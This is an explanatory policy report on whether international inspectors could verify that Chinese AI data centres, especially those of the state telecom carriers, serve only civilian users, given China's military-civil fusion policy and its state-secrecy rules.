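# Military-civil fusion, state-owned telecom computing and civilian-only AI inspection in China

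## What civilian-only AI inspection is and why China's state computing network complicates it

Civilian-only AI inspection is a proposed form of monitoring in which international or foreign inspectors would visit data centres that do civilian AI work but not military ones. No such regime exists. Researchers and some governments are interested in it because the most capable AI models need very large numbers of specialised processors, housed in buildings that inspectors can find and enter, and because hardly anyone expects a government to admit foreigners to a military computing site.

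Civilian-only inspection assumes that civilian data centres can be told apart from military ones, which is hard to take for granted in China. Three state-owned telecom companies run much of the country's AI computing, and they sell it to government and security bodies as well as to ordinary businesses, under a national policy of joining military and civilian technology. If the government lists one of their data centres as open to inspection (a declared site) and the army rents part of it, inspectors with a civilian mandate may have no right to be there, or the government may show them more than it meant to.

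### What inspectors would check

The simplest job is to count AI chips, the processors built to run AI models. The count gives an upper limit on how much computing a site can do. A hall with 10,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H200), could perform 10^19 operations per second. That is 10 EFLOPS, in the unit China uses to report its computing capacity. Chips sit idle part of the time while they wait for data. If the hall averages 40% of its theoretical speed for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, it performs about 10^25 operations.

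That figure has a legal meaning. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. An agreement that capped or licensed training runs would probably use the same type of threshold, so inspectors would want to know the size of a site's training runs as well as its chip count. They couldn't work out the first from the second, because the same 10,000 chips could be used for a month to train one large model or to answer millions of users' requests. To tell which had happened, inspectors would need records of which chips worked together and for how long.

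Under some agreements, inspectors would also need to establish which models a site runs, for instance to confirm that nobody there is running a model the parties have banned. Inspectors learn more about a site's customers with each step down this list. Counting chips reveals little about who uses them, but a record of which model ran, when and for whom could expose a company's trade secrets or a military programme. Arms control has techniques for this problem, called managed access, which let the host hide some things as long as it answers the inspectors' question.

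### Why the rules stop at civilian AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) covers only civilian AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies or projects, against shared standards of oversight. Certified states could refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting AI hardware to those states. China's own regulator would carry out the inspections, and the international body would judge whether the regulator did its job.

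Trager and colleagues borrowed partly from civil aviation, which has a long-standing military exclusion (a clause that keeps military sites or users outside an agreement). The 1944 Chicago Convention, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization, applies only to civil aircraft and excludes those in military, customs and police service. This works tolerably well because an aircraft is normally in only one kind of service on a given flight. A data centre can serve military and civilian users at the same time, with an army's computing job running one rack away from a supermarket's.

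The best-known exclusion in AI law is in the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who markets or uses them. According to its preamble, the Act still covers systems that have both an excluded purpose and a civilian one, as well as military systems later put to civilian use. But the Act governs AI systems and models, not the buildings they run in. It also binds providers within a single legal order, whose courts can settle disputes over a system's purpose, whereas two rival powers have no shared court to do this.

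The United Nations made the same distinction in August 2025, when the General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and confined it to the non-military domain. The panel's 40 experts assess research on AI. Because the panel has no inspectors, the restriction hardly hinders its work in practice, but it shows how readily governments adopt a civilian-only limit.

Lawmakers and negotiators have reasons to exclude military AI. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so a law that covered defence ministries would have invited a legal challenge. In international talks, the motive is more often bargaining. States that would never open a military laboratory to inspectors may still accept common rules for commercial AI, and a narrow agreement seems better than none. But every military exclusion needs a test for what counts as military, and a government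 that controls the test can remove a site it doesn't want inspected by relabelling it as military.

### Military-civil fusion and the state carriers

Military-civil fusion is China's state policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Deng Xiaoping's government had earlier spoken of "combining" military and civilian industry, mostly to put underused arms factories to work on consumer goods, and Hu Jintao's leadership was using the word "fusion" in the late 2000s. In March 2015 Xi Jinping told military delegates to the national legislature that fusion was now a national strategy. In January 2017 the party leadership created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, headed by Xi, and that October the party wrote the strategy into its constitution.

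Military-civil fusion was extended to AI almost immediately. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that called for civilian AI to support military command and defence equipment, for defence research to be put to civilian use, and for the two sides to share their research platforms. In his report to the 2022 party congress, Xi used a different phrase, "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities", for much the same aim.

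The military-civil fusion policy shows that China's leadership wants to join the two sectors, and the creation of a high-level commission suggests that they were not joining by themselves. Outsiders can read too much into the policy, which does not establish that any particular data centre runs military workloads. But because of it, a foreign inspector can no longer presume that a commercial building has a commercial purpose unless something indicates otherwise.

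The data centres that matter most here belong to the state carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. They run the country's mobile and broadband networks, and each now also has a large cloud business that rents out computing. Their customers are tenants, meaning that their work runs in a data centre someone else owns. Some tenants are security users, meaning the armed forces, the police, the intelligence services or the defence industry. The carriers' sites also form part of the national computing network, a linked system built up around a 2022 programme called East Data, West Computing. The network lets work from the crowded eastern cities run in western provinces, where land and power are cheaper. So an inspector at a carrier's site has to ask who the tenants are and whether the same tenants will be there next week.

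### Two measures of dual-use technology

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have agreed limits on many of them. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 paper by the American political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines why agreement is much harder in some cases than in others. It covers 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, and 29 episodes in which states negotiated over them or might have, and scores each technology on two measures.

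Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical features, whether military and civilian versions share a development path, how states deploy them, and how quickly states can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a deal needs more monitoring, because an outsider can see a violation without recognizing it.

Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection reveals about the host beyond what the agreement covers, because other equipment relies on the same technology or is kept at the same site. Nuclear plants are mostly separate from other facilities, so inspectors there learn little beyond nuclear matters.

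Vaynman and Volpe's historical cases fall into four groups:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the superpowers agreed limits | Warships: the naval powers agreed limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states agreed limits and accepted intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite weapons: three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989, no agreement |

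In the bottom right corner, the "dead zone", a deal needs close inspection because military and civilian uses look alike, but the host can't accept it because the technology is used so widely that inspectors could learn other secrets. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons without inspections, because many ordinary spacecraft could attack a satellite, and that inspections risked revealing American secrets about much more than those weapons. Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had serious verification problems ever since.

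Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category. Military systems will probably look like civilian ones from outside, with any sign of their purpose buried in the code, and states will resist opening that code because AI will be part of so much else. This is a forecast in the article's conclusion, not a finding from its data. AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied, and their rules for choosing cases exclude components such as microprocessors because these are not weapons in themselves. They also studied limits on military technology, whereas a civilian-only regime would not limit military AI. Their framework is still relevant because inspectors who must stay out of military work first have to know which work is military. And if an army's computing jobs run in the same hall as a bank's, the host risks revealing military information even though the inspectors came only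 to check the bank's.

In one of Vaynman and Volpe's cases, by contrast, military and civilian technology became easier to tell apart, and this case may be the most useful for China. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on long-range missiles. American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites, so Washington asked for extensive inspections of both. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles into hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could now distinguish the two, so Washington dropped its demand for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change more to the rockets and how the Soviets deployed them than to better satellites.

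How easily outsiders can tell military from civilian computing therefore depends partly on a government's choices. Beijing could put military computing in separate buildings with their own power supply and network links, which would make the rest much easier to inspect. Military-civil fusion encourages the opposite, sharing between military and civilian users, as with the boosters and launch sites of 1964. How far it has led to shared computing is a factual question about procurement and engineering.

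### Where diplomacy stands

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but so far they have not discussed anything an inspector could check. During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, this became a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents.

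Both governments published their own wording, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set side by side. The two passages match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the State Council writes "AI". Neither mentions verification, inspection or data centres, and neither does the notice in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would tell the other.

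Military AI came up when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by the Xinhua reporters Yang and Wang (2026), is more general. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but does not mention military decisions or verification. It is therefore uncertain whether Beijing regards the military point as a commitment, and Bessent described no way to check it.

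Inspecting data centres could not verify a promise that a human will approve an attack, because the number of chips in Guizhou does not show whether an officer gave that approval. Vaynman and Volpe suggested that, for technologies in the dead zone, states might do better to agree on this kind of behaviour than on capabilities, but conceded that the other side would learn of a breach only after the damage. The prospects for anything more intrusive look modest for now. At the same Shenzhen talks, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, saying it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

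If the two governments ever negotiate inspections, they will have to decide what to do about the carriers. There are three main positions. Sceptics hold that nobody can certify any Chinese data centre as civilian, because the state can put military work into any of them, so a civilian-only regime would inspect whatever Beijing chose to show. Others answer that the host can, in practice, keep military computing separate and let inspectors see the rest, and that the armed forces have their own reasons to want the two kept apart. A third group would drop the distinction and inspect every AI site above a certain size, whoever uses it.

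## The case that no Chinese data centre can be certified as civilian

The sceptics' case comes mostly from Americans who were advising other Americans on whom to buy from, invest in or connect to, not designing an inspection regime. The US Defense Department publishes a list of Chinese companies that it considers military. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, has investigated the carriers' business in the United States. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, writes about military-civil fusion. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit, has surveyed China's AI data centres with the intelligence company Strider. They share the premise that no company in China can keep its computers from the state if the state wants them. If that is true, a civilian-only inspection regime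 cannot work.

### From ownership to a certificate that expires

The argument starts with ownership. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), a government body, holds the state's stake in the parent companies of all three carriers. Parts of these groups trade on stock exchanges, but outside investors do not control them. In 2018 SASAC held 96.5% of the voting equity in China Unicom's parent. The Communist Party also chooses the carriers' leaders. In August 2015 it had the chairmen of China Telecom and China Unicom swap jobs, although the two companies compete. Xi has since given the party committees inside state-owned companies a larger role, according to Kot's 2025 Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*. The committees now initiate the main strategic decisions, and the chief executive turns them into concrete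 proposals.

The argument also relies on Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, under which organisations and citizens "shall support, assist in and cooperate in national intelligence work", in the translation Kot quotes, and must keep secret what they know of that work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for this help. In a March 2025 letter to China Telecom, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) concluded that Chinese businesses "can be compelled to assist with intelligence activities", and that the company's American network and cloud operations could therefore expose customers to spying or sabotage.

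The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 applies when a threat to national security leads the state to mobilise. Under Article 5, citizens and organisations must prepare for mobilisation in peacetime and carry out their assigned tasks once it begins. Article 55 obliges every organisation and individual to accept the lawful requisition of civilian resources. These include facilities, equipment and premises, so a carrier's data centre easily qualifies.

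If the state can call on any site, a site with only civilian tenants may later take on a military one. A car factory needs new tooling before it can build armoured vehicles, but a data centre can start a military workload as soon as someone loads it. An inspector's certificate would therefore cover only the day of the visit. Kot draws a parallel with the 1909 Declaration of London, which sorted seaborne goods into those used only for war, those with both uses and those unlikely to serve an army, so that navies would know what they could seize. Governments abandoned the distinction as soon as the First World War began, because in a total war almost any goods could help the enemy.

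FDD's *Defusing Military-Civil Fusion* (2021) takes the argument further, holding that Beijing fuses "outputs" as well as inputs, using both commercial and military positions abroad to gain power over other countries. The report cites China Telecom's military-civil fusion division and its 2017 cooperation agreement with the Eastern Theater Command, the part of the armed forces that faces Taiwan. It also counts purely civilian infrastructure as part of the strategy where it makes other countries dependent on China. This definition is too broad for inspection, though it may be a sensible way to think about foreign investment. Nothing an inspector found inside a building could show that the building lay outside military-civil fusion. Inspectors need a narrower question, such as whether a site runs workloads for the armed forces or another security user.

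### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Defense Department to name the "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States every year until the end of 2030. A company can qualify in either of two ways.

The first way is through a tie to the state. A company meets this test if it belongs to, takes orders from, acts for or is affiliated with the armed forces, the police, the security services or certain civilian bodies, including SASAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms. The second is to be a "military-civil fusion contributor". The department looks for markers such as an affiliation with MIIT or the army, an address in a military-civil fusion zone, a licence to make military goods, or state help connected with military-industrial planning.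 It has counted industrial-policy awards such as "Little Giant", which Beijing gives to promising smaller manufacturers, as such help. In both cases the company must also do commercial business and operate, directly or indirectly, in the United States.

The department can therefore list a company without showing that it has ever done military work. The earliest lists, from 2020 and 2021, gave no reasons, as FDD complained at the time. The latest list gives reasons and includes all three carriers. The department released a version in February 2026, quickly withdrew it ahead of Trump's trip to Beijing, and published the list on June 8, according to FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026). The reasons below come from the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*.

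| Company | Main business | Reason printed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Telecoms and cloud | Directly owned and controlled by SASAC |
| China Telecom, including its cloud arm Tianyi Cloud | Telecoms and cloud | Directly owned and controlled by SASAC |
| China Unicom | Telecoms and cloud | Directly controlled by SASAC |
| China Three Gorges | Dams and power | Directly owned and controlled by SASAC |
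| China State Shipbuilding | Warships and merchant ships | Indirectly owned by SASAC |
| COSCO Shipping | Shipping | Owned and controlled by SASAC; officially acts on behalf of the army; indirect tie to the defence-industry regulator; state help linked to military-industrial planning |

The department gave the same reason for listing China Mobile and China Telecom as it gave for a company that builds dams. It did not call any of the carriers a military-civil fusion contributor. For 22 of the list's 80 entries, SASAC is the only basis. The entry for COSCO Shipping shows that the department states a military connection when it wants to rely on one.

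The missing detail does not show that the carriers lack military ties, though. China State Shipbuilding builds the navy's warships, yet its entry is also a single line about SASAC. Alibaba's entry cites only links to SASAC and MIIT, yet FDD noted that the White House had accused the company in November 2025 of helping the Chinese military find weaknesses in American networks. Once the department has a sufficient legal ground, it has little reason to publish a second, especially one that depends on secret intelligence. A carrier's listing therefore shows that the state owns it, which nobody disputes, but not what runs in its data centres.

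American judges have also found fault with individual listings. In August 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from listing the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec (Tao, 2026, *US judge's halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec*). The Pentagon had cited indirect ownership by SASAC, among other ties. By November the company was off the list, because the judge found that officials had confused the share of a fund's portfolio invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner*). Alibaba won a reprieve in July (Dent, 2026, *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*).

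A US federal appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider whether the drone-maker DJI contributes to China's defence industry, holding that the lower court "erred by relying only on the unclassified record" (quoted in Chu (2026), *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI's Pentagon listing*). Some of the evidence behind Pentagon listings may therefore be secret, and an international inspectorate could not use it unless Washington shared it.

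The carriers are unlikely to win a similar case, since SASAC's ownership of them is public record. But the list serves a different purpose from a certificate. The Pentagon uses it to decide which companies not to do business with, so it can include a company whose buildings are entirely civilian. If inspectors used the same test, they would have to exclude every data centre belonging to a Chinese state company before looking at any of them.

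### Why the US telecom regulator shut the carriers out

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, has reasoned in a similar way. A company needs its permission to carry calls between the United States and other countries. The FCC refused China Mobile's application in 2019, revoked China Telecom's permission in 2021 and revoked China Unicom's in January 2022. It found that the Chinese government could exploit, influence and control the companies, and that they would very probably have to comply with its requests without independent court review. It also faulted China Telecom and China Unicom for not being candid with American officials. Most of this reasoning is a prediction about what the companies would do under pressure, which is a reasonable ground for refusing a licence but a weaker one for a finding about what they are doing now.

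In 2026 the FCC also proposed to ban American carriers from connecting their networks to those of Chinese operators. China Unicom's US subsidiary objected that this would break up part of the global communications network (Qi, 2026, *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections*). On November 19 the FCC voted to bar the three carriers from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). China's commerce ministry replied that the FCC had acted "without any factual basis" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China slams 'malicious' US ban on telecom firms' phone number access*). The vote was largely about illegal robocalls, so it has little bearing on military computing.

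The House committee has come closer to evidence of actual use. In August 2026 it reported that the carriers had kept equipment and other operations in the United States after the FCC's decisions, and that these might have given Chinese hackers an opening, according to FDD's *New Congressional Investigation Alleges Banned Chinese Firms Never Left Domestic Networks* (2026). Its main example was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that had broken into American phone companies. In internet routing records from four days in September 2024, the committee found the network of China Mobile's international arm at least 192 times on routes to servers that US officials had linked to the hackers, Defense One (2026) reported. The committee did not allege that staff at China Mobile's US company knew.

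If it is right, hackers benefited from a carrier's network while the carrier's local employees may not have known. The same could happen in a data centre. The committee's staff also questioned carrier employees under oath, and a compliance official at China Unicom's US subsidiary said that the subsidiary provided services for its Chinese parent without asking who the parent's customers were. The subsidiary told the committee that it had received no requests from the Chinese government and had no dealings with the military, but the official's testimony suggests that it might not have known if either statement was false. A site manager in Guizhou could likewise give inspectors an honest assurance without knowing whether it was true.

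### Distinguishability as a property of a whole country

Vaynman and Volpe treated distinguishability mainly as a feature of a technology, but Kot argues that it also depends on the country that has the technology. The technology alone cannot explain why American officials worry much less about Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress in the same field.

Kot traces the difference to two features of a country's political economy. The first is how far business answers to the state, which a foreign government can judge from party committees in companies, state shareholdings and laws that oblige firms to support state aims. The second is how closely the civilian and military economies are joined, which it can judge from a national fusion strategy, how often the army adopts commercial products and how many civilian companies began as defence factories. Where both ties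 are strong, outsiders stop assessing companies one by one. A company under sanctions can reappear under a new name, and checking each successor is slow and expensive, so a rule for the whole country is simpler.

Kot tests this on US export controls since the 1990s. For years Washington let China buy dual-use goods for civilian customers and refused sales that would directly and significantly help its armed forces. As American officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian from military uses, they moved towards restricting advanced technology for the whole country, most sharply with the controls on AI chips in October 2022. This history fits the sceptics' argument and suggests that a civilian-only inspection regime would come under similar pressure, with each doubtful site making the others harder to trust.

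The thesis gives less support to the claim that the sceptics are right. Kot describes distinguishability as an interpretation, "not a material fact", and measures it through American perceptions, mostly from English-language sources. The thesis also studies only one country, as Kot acknowledges, so it is hard to rule out other explanations for the tighter controls, such as general rivalry. Kot also distinguishes state control from military work, since a state-owned company might make only commercial goods and a private contractor might make only weapons.

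### Could be used and is used

Ownership and law would let Beijing put military work into any data centre in China. Because they apply equally to every site, they don't help an inspector tell a site running army workloads from one serving supermarkets. If a certificate must guarantee that a site will stay civilian, the sceptics are right that nobody can issue one. The same would be true in many other countries, including the United States, where the government also has emergency powers over companies. If a certificate states only that inspectors found no military workloads over a given period, it depends on evidence about that site.

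The evidence that comes closest to supporting this claim is Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), which identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, 106 of them complete or operating, and called the Chinese military "a central beneficiary" of the building programme. Strider and SCSP searched 856 organisations, comprising 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers plus their parent companies, for ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or bodies under US restrictions. They found at least one tie for 88, or about 10%.

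That falls far short of showing that every site does military work, although searches of public records will miss whatever the army keeps secret. The count also relies partly on the Pentagon's judgement, because Strider and SCSP treated inclusion on a US government list of Chinese military companies as a tie to the army. A carrier could therefore be counted without having any army contract. But the 10% refers to organisations, and one operator with army ties may be involved in dozens of data centres, so the share of affected sites could be much higher.

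The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center stands out in the survey because it advertises "smart military" services, including drone development, military databases and image analysis for combat. It opened in 2022 as a general-purpose facility. The advertising is evidence about this particular building, though it shows only that the operator wants military customers, not that it has any. Two state-owned companies founded the centre with Huawei, and neither was on a US restriction list when the survey came out. An inspector who relied on such lists could have missed them while treating every carrier site as military.

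The National Intelligence Law is a more immediate problem for inspectors than the Mobilisation Law because it applies in peacetime and demands secrecy. Requisition under the Mobilisation Law follows a decision by the national legislature's standing committee and an order from the president, and by then an inspection agreement with a rival power would probably already be in trouble. Article 8 of the National Intelligence Law requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of organisations, but a carrier has no obvious independent court in which to rely on that. If an intelligence agency rented part of a declared site, staff might break the law by telling inspectors. Inspectors could then place little weight on assurances even from honest staff, and would need evidence that does not depend on anyone's word, such as measurements from the machines themselves.

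## The case that military and civilian computing in China can be told apart

The Chinese government has struggled since the early 1980s to bring its civilian and defence industries together. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai described the difficulties in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They were answering American officials who spoke of fusion as if China had already achieved it. Kania and Laskai thought it was "primarily aspirational" and read Xi's forceful language about it as a sign that progress had stalled.

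They largely blame vested interests and paperwork. State-owned arms conglomerates had monopolies to protect, and some senior officers kept buying from companies they knew, partly because of graft. Private technology firms could usually earn more from commercial customers, and those that did want army contracts faced slow licensing and secrecy checks. Chinese experts estimated that only 2% of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. More than 35 military-civil fusion investment funds had announced a planned total of over $68.5 billion, but some appeared not to have spent what they raised, or to have overstated it.

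Kania and Laskai also disputed the claim that Chinese law compels companies to take part in military-civil fusion. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, had said in 2020 that Chinese companies must share technology with the army "under penalty of law", but Kania and Laskai found no such statute. China's legislature had put a fusion law on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but had not passed it. The national security and intelligence laws do impose broad duties to assist the state, but Kania and Laskai thought these duties too vague to support an industrial policy.

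They accepted that the party could force a company to hand over a particular technology with or without a law. In a shorter version for Defense One (2021), they added that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the army. But they doubted that coercion could work routinely. Companies can stall, as the ride-hailing company Didi did when it gave the internet regulator paper printouts in response to a request for user data.

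This evidence applies less to the state carriers than to the rest of the economy. The 2% figure counts private firms, and most of the barriers that Kania and Laskai describe keep private firms out. The carriers already belong to the state, and the army can use their services without much adaptation. It is more relevant that even state-owned companies do not always follow party orders, and often comply only symbolically when they do. This gives reason to doubt that every order from Beijing reaches every data centre, but not to assume that a carrier would turn away a military customer.

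### How the picture changed after 2021

In April 2023 Kania addressed the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, still called fusion "incomplete and aspirational", but also "a critical enabler" of China's rise as a military power. Incomplete data suggested that the share of companies qualified for and active in military work had grown. Kania warned against relying on this share, because a few capable suppliers can matter more than hundreds of minor ones. Progress had been faster in emerging industries than in traditional arms-making, which counts against treating AI as an exception.

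In more recent testimony to the same commission, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, Lin (2026) cited a 2025 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that companies and research institutes outside the traditional defence industry were taking a growing part in the army's AI work. Lin, who runs a cyber company, argued that the line between commercial and military data in China is "often less meaningful in practice" than in law. Most of the testimony concerns espionage against American networks, so it has little information on who uses which data centre. But it makes the 2021 brief a poor guide to how many companies now work with the army.

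Outsiders may also find it harder to track which institutions work with the military. In 2021 Kania and Laskai wrote that many of these institutions were fairly easy to identify because they advertised the work. But in 2023 Kania warned about new restrictions on foreign access to Chinese academic databases.

### Why an army would avoid shared machines

The better argument that military and civilian computing can be told apart rests on the army's own interest in secrecy, not on how many companies take part in fusion. In a shared data centre, the operator's administrators control the machines that run every tenant's work, so one stolen password or bribed technician could expose all of it. A site declared for inspection would be riskier still, because foreign inspectors would visit it. The army therefore has good reason to keep its targeting data elsewhere, and a civilian-only regime would leave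 it free to do so.

Chinese law also supports this view. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) classifies state secrets as top secret, secret or confidential, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decides what counts as a military secret. Article 31 forbids storing or processing state secrets on unclassified systems. Operators must give each classified system its own protective equipment, and must plan, build and run the two together.

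The implementing regulations, in force since September 2024, also require a body authorised by the national secrecy administration to test the system, and secrecy officials at city level or above to approve it, before anyone uses it. The operator must then repeat a risk assessment every year for a top-secret system and every two years for the others. The most sensitive information on a system determines how much protection the system needs, so a carrier that ran one top-secret job across a large shared cluster would have to protect the whole cluster as top secret. Building a small separate cluster would normally be cheaper.

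The testing and approval requirements partly answer the sceptics' point that a data centre can switch to military work as soon as someone loads it. The chips can switch at once, but classified work cannot lawfully begin until both steps are finished. In a crisis officials might skip them, and unclassified military work requires neither.

### Certificates, cables and closed rooms

Companies that supply weapons need certificates as well. The government has cut the main ones from four to three: a licence to research and produce weapons, a qualification as an equipment contractor, and a secrecy qualification. About 1,000 private companies held the licence in 2016, and about 2,300 held the contractor qualification in 2018, according to Kania. To do classified business, a company must employ Chinese nationals for it and use premises and equipment that meet state standards. Companies with a secrecy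 qualification may not pass classified work to a firm that lacks one, and buyers must check the certificate.

In 2021 a company with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong or Macau, could not get the licences it needed to participate fully in military-civil fusion. The security company Qihoo 360 left the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty. The general conditions in the 2024 regulations do not mention foreign shareholders, but they leave room for other rules that might. If the bar still applies to the carriers, which are partly publicly traded, they would have to put classified defence work in a subsidiary without outside shareholders, which inspectors could look for by name.

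But these certificates are better at identifying weapons makers than companies that rent out computing. The secrecy qualification is compulsory for handling classified documents and media, integrating classified computer systems, weapons work and building classified military facilities. The list doesn't include renting out computing, though some of it might count as systems integration. For other classified business, the buyer need only check that the company is competent and can keep secrets, and sign a secrecy agreement with it. Certificates also apply to companies rather than individual buildings, and one company may own dozens of buildings.

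Network separation used to be the clearest boundary between military and civilian computing. The 2010 version of China's state secrets law forbade anyone to connect a classified computer to the internet or another public network. The 2024 version forbids it only where the connection lacks effective secrecy measures that meet state standards (NPC Observer, 2024). The absence of any outside connection in a closed hall is still good evidence of separation, but an inspector who finds a cable can no longer infer that someone has broken the law.

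The armed forces may have stricter rules. Article 63 leaves their detailed secrecy rules to the Central Military Commission, so the civilian law is only an indirect guide to military networks. Police and state security bodies have separate arrangements for testing and approving their classified systems. The rules for a rented hall therefore depend partly on which type of security user rents it.

The rules on places may be the most useful to inspectors. An organisation that handles state secrets must designate the rooms where it concentrates them and register those rooms with secrecy officials. Opening a place that is closed on secrecy grounds requires official approval. Separate regulations on protecting important military industrial facilities, issued jointly by the State Council and the Central Military Commission, took effect in September 2025, according to Global Times' *China unveils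 regulations on protecting military industrial facilities* (2025). If a carrier follows the rules, a classified hall inside one of its data centres will already have a defined boundary, and secrecy officials will know where it is.

| Boundary | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approved classified systems | Whether a closed hall has its own machines, staff and entrance | Unclassified military work in the open halls |
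| Secrecy and supplier certificates | Which subsidiaries hold them, if Beijing shares the register | Which buildings those subsidiaries use |
| Network safeguards | Where the cables from a closed hall lead | What passes over an encrypted link, or on a drive carried by hand |
| Registered secret locations | Whether the closed area matches the floor plan | Everything that happens inside it |

China wrote these rules to keep its secrets from foreigners, so it has its own reasons to enforce them, which makes them more believable than a promise made to foreign inspectors. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it enforces them. The implementing regulations provide for discipline against officials who use an unapproved classified system or hire an unqualified contractor, which suggests that the drafters thought both were likely.

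### Beijing's account of fusion

The Chinese government presents fusion as a sensible way to run a country and does not claim that its civilian and military sectors are separate. Kania quotes a 2016 policy document from the party leadership, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which said that economic development should give national defence "a more solid material foundation" and that stronger defence should make the economy more secure. In 2017 Xi told the party congress that making the country prosperous and making its military strong should "go hand in hand".

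Beijing also argues that Washington practices military-civil fusion too. Chinese scholars use their term for fusion to describe the Pentagon's ties with American business, and Kania and Laskai found that Chinese experts regarded the United States as the most fused country. They added that American condemnation of fusion had exposed Washington to charges of hypocrisy from the Chinese government.

When the Pentagon published its latest list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of misusing national security to justify discriminatory trade measures, according to Asia Times. Alibaba rejected the Pentagon's claims and said it operated independently of the military. The embassy's complaint was about American motives and does not rule out a carrier having army tenants, since a government that considers such business legitimate has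 no need to deny it.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 does not mention military-civil fusion by name, though it calls for stronger "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", close to the phrase Xi used in 2022. Asia Times suggested that Beijing may have left out the term to remove an irritant from relations with Washington. The aim appears to be unchanged, so the omission is weak evidence of any new separation between military and civilian work. If Beijing did list carrier sites as civilian and open to inspection, that commitment would be more specific than anything in its statements on fusion, and inspectors could test it.

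### Military work that is not secret

A good deal of useful military AI work involves no secrets, so the secrecy rules don't cover it. In testimony to the commission, Lin listed coding help for cyber operations, answering questions for military decision-makers and producing fake content for influence campaigns as military uses of language models. Some of this work will involve classified information, but an officer can write software or translate foreign news on an ordinary commercial service without revealing much.

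Research is even harder to classify as military or civilian. The army's Rocket Force has sponsored an AI image recognition competition, which Kania thought could advance automated targeting. Baidu and iFlytek, two commercial AI companies, helped the Central Military Commission's equipment department organise a contest in machine reading for military intelligence. If the organisers supply unclassified images or text, the secrecy law does not stop a university team from training its entry on chips rented from a carrier, and an inspector would see a student group training an image classifier.

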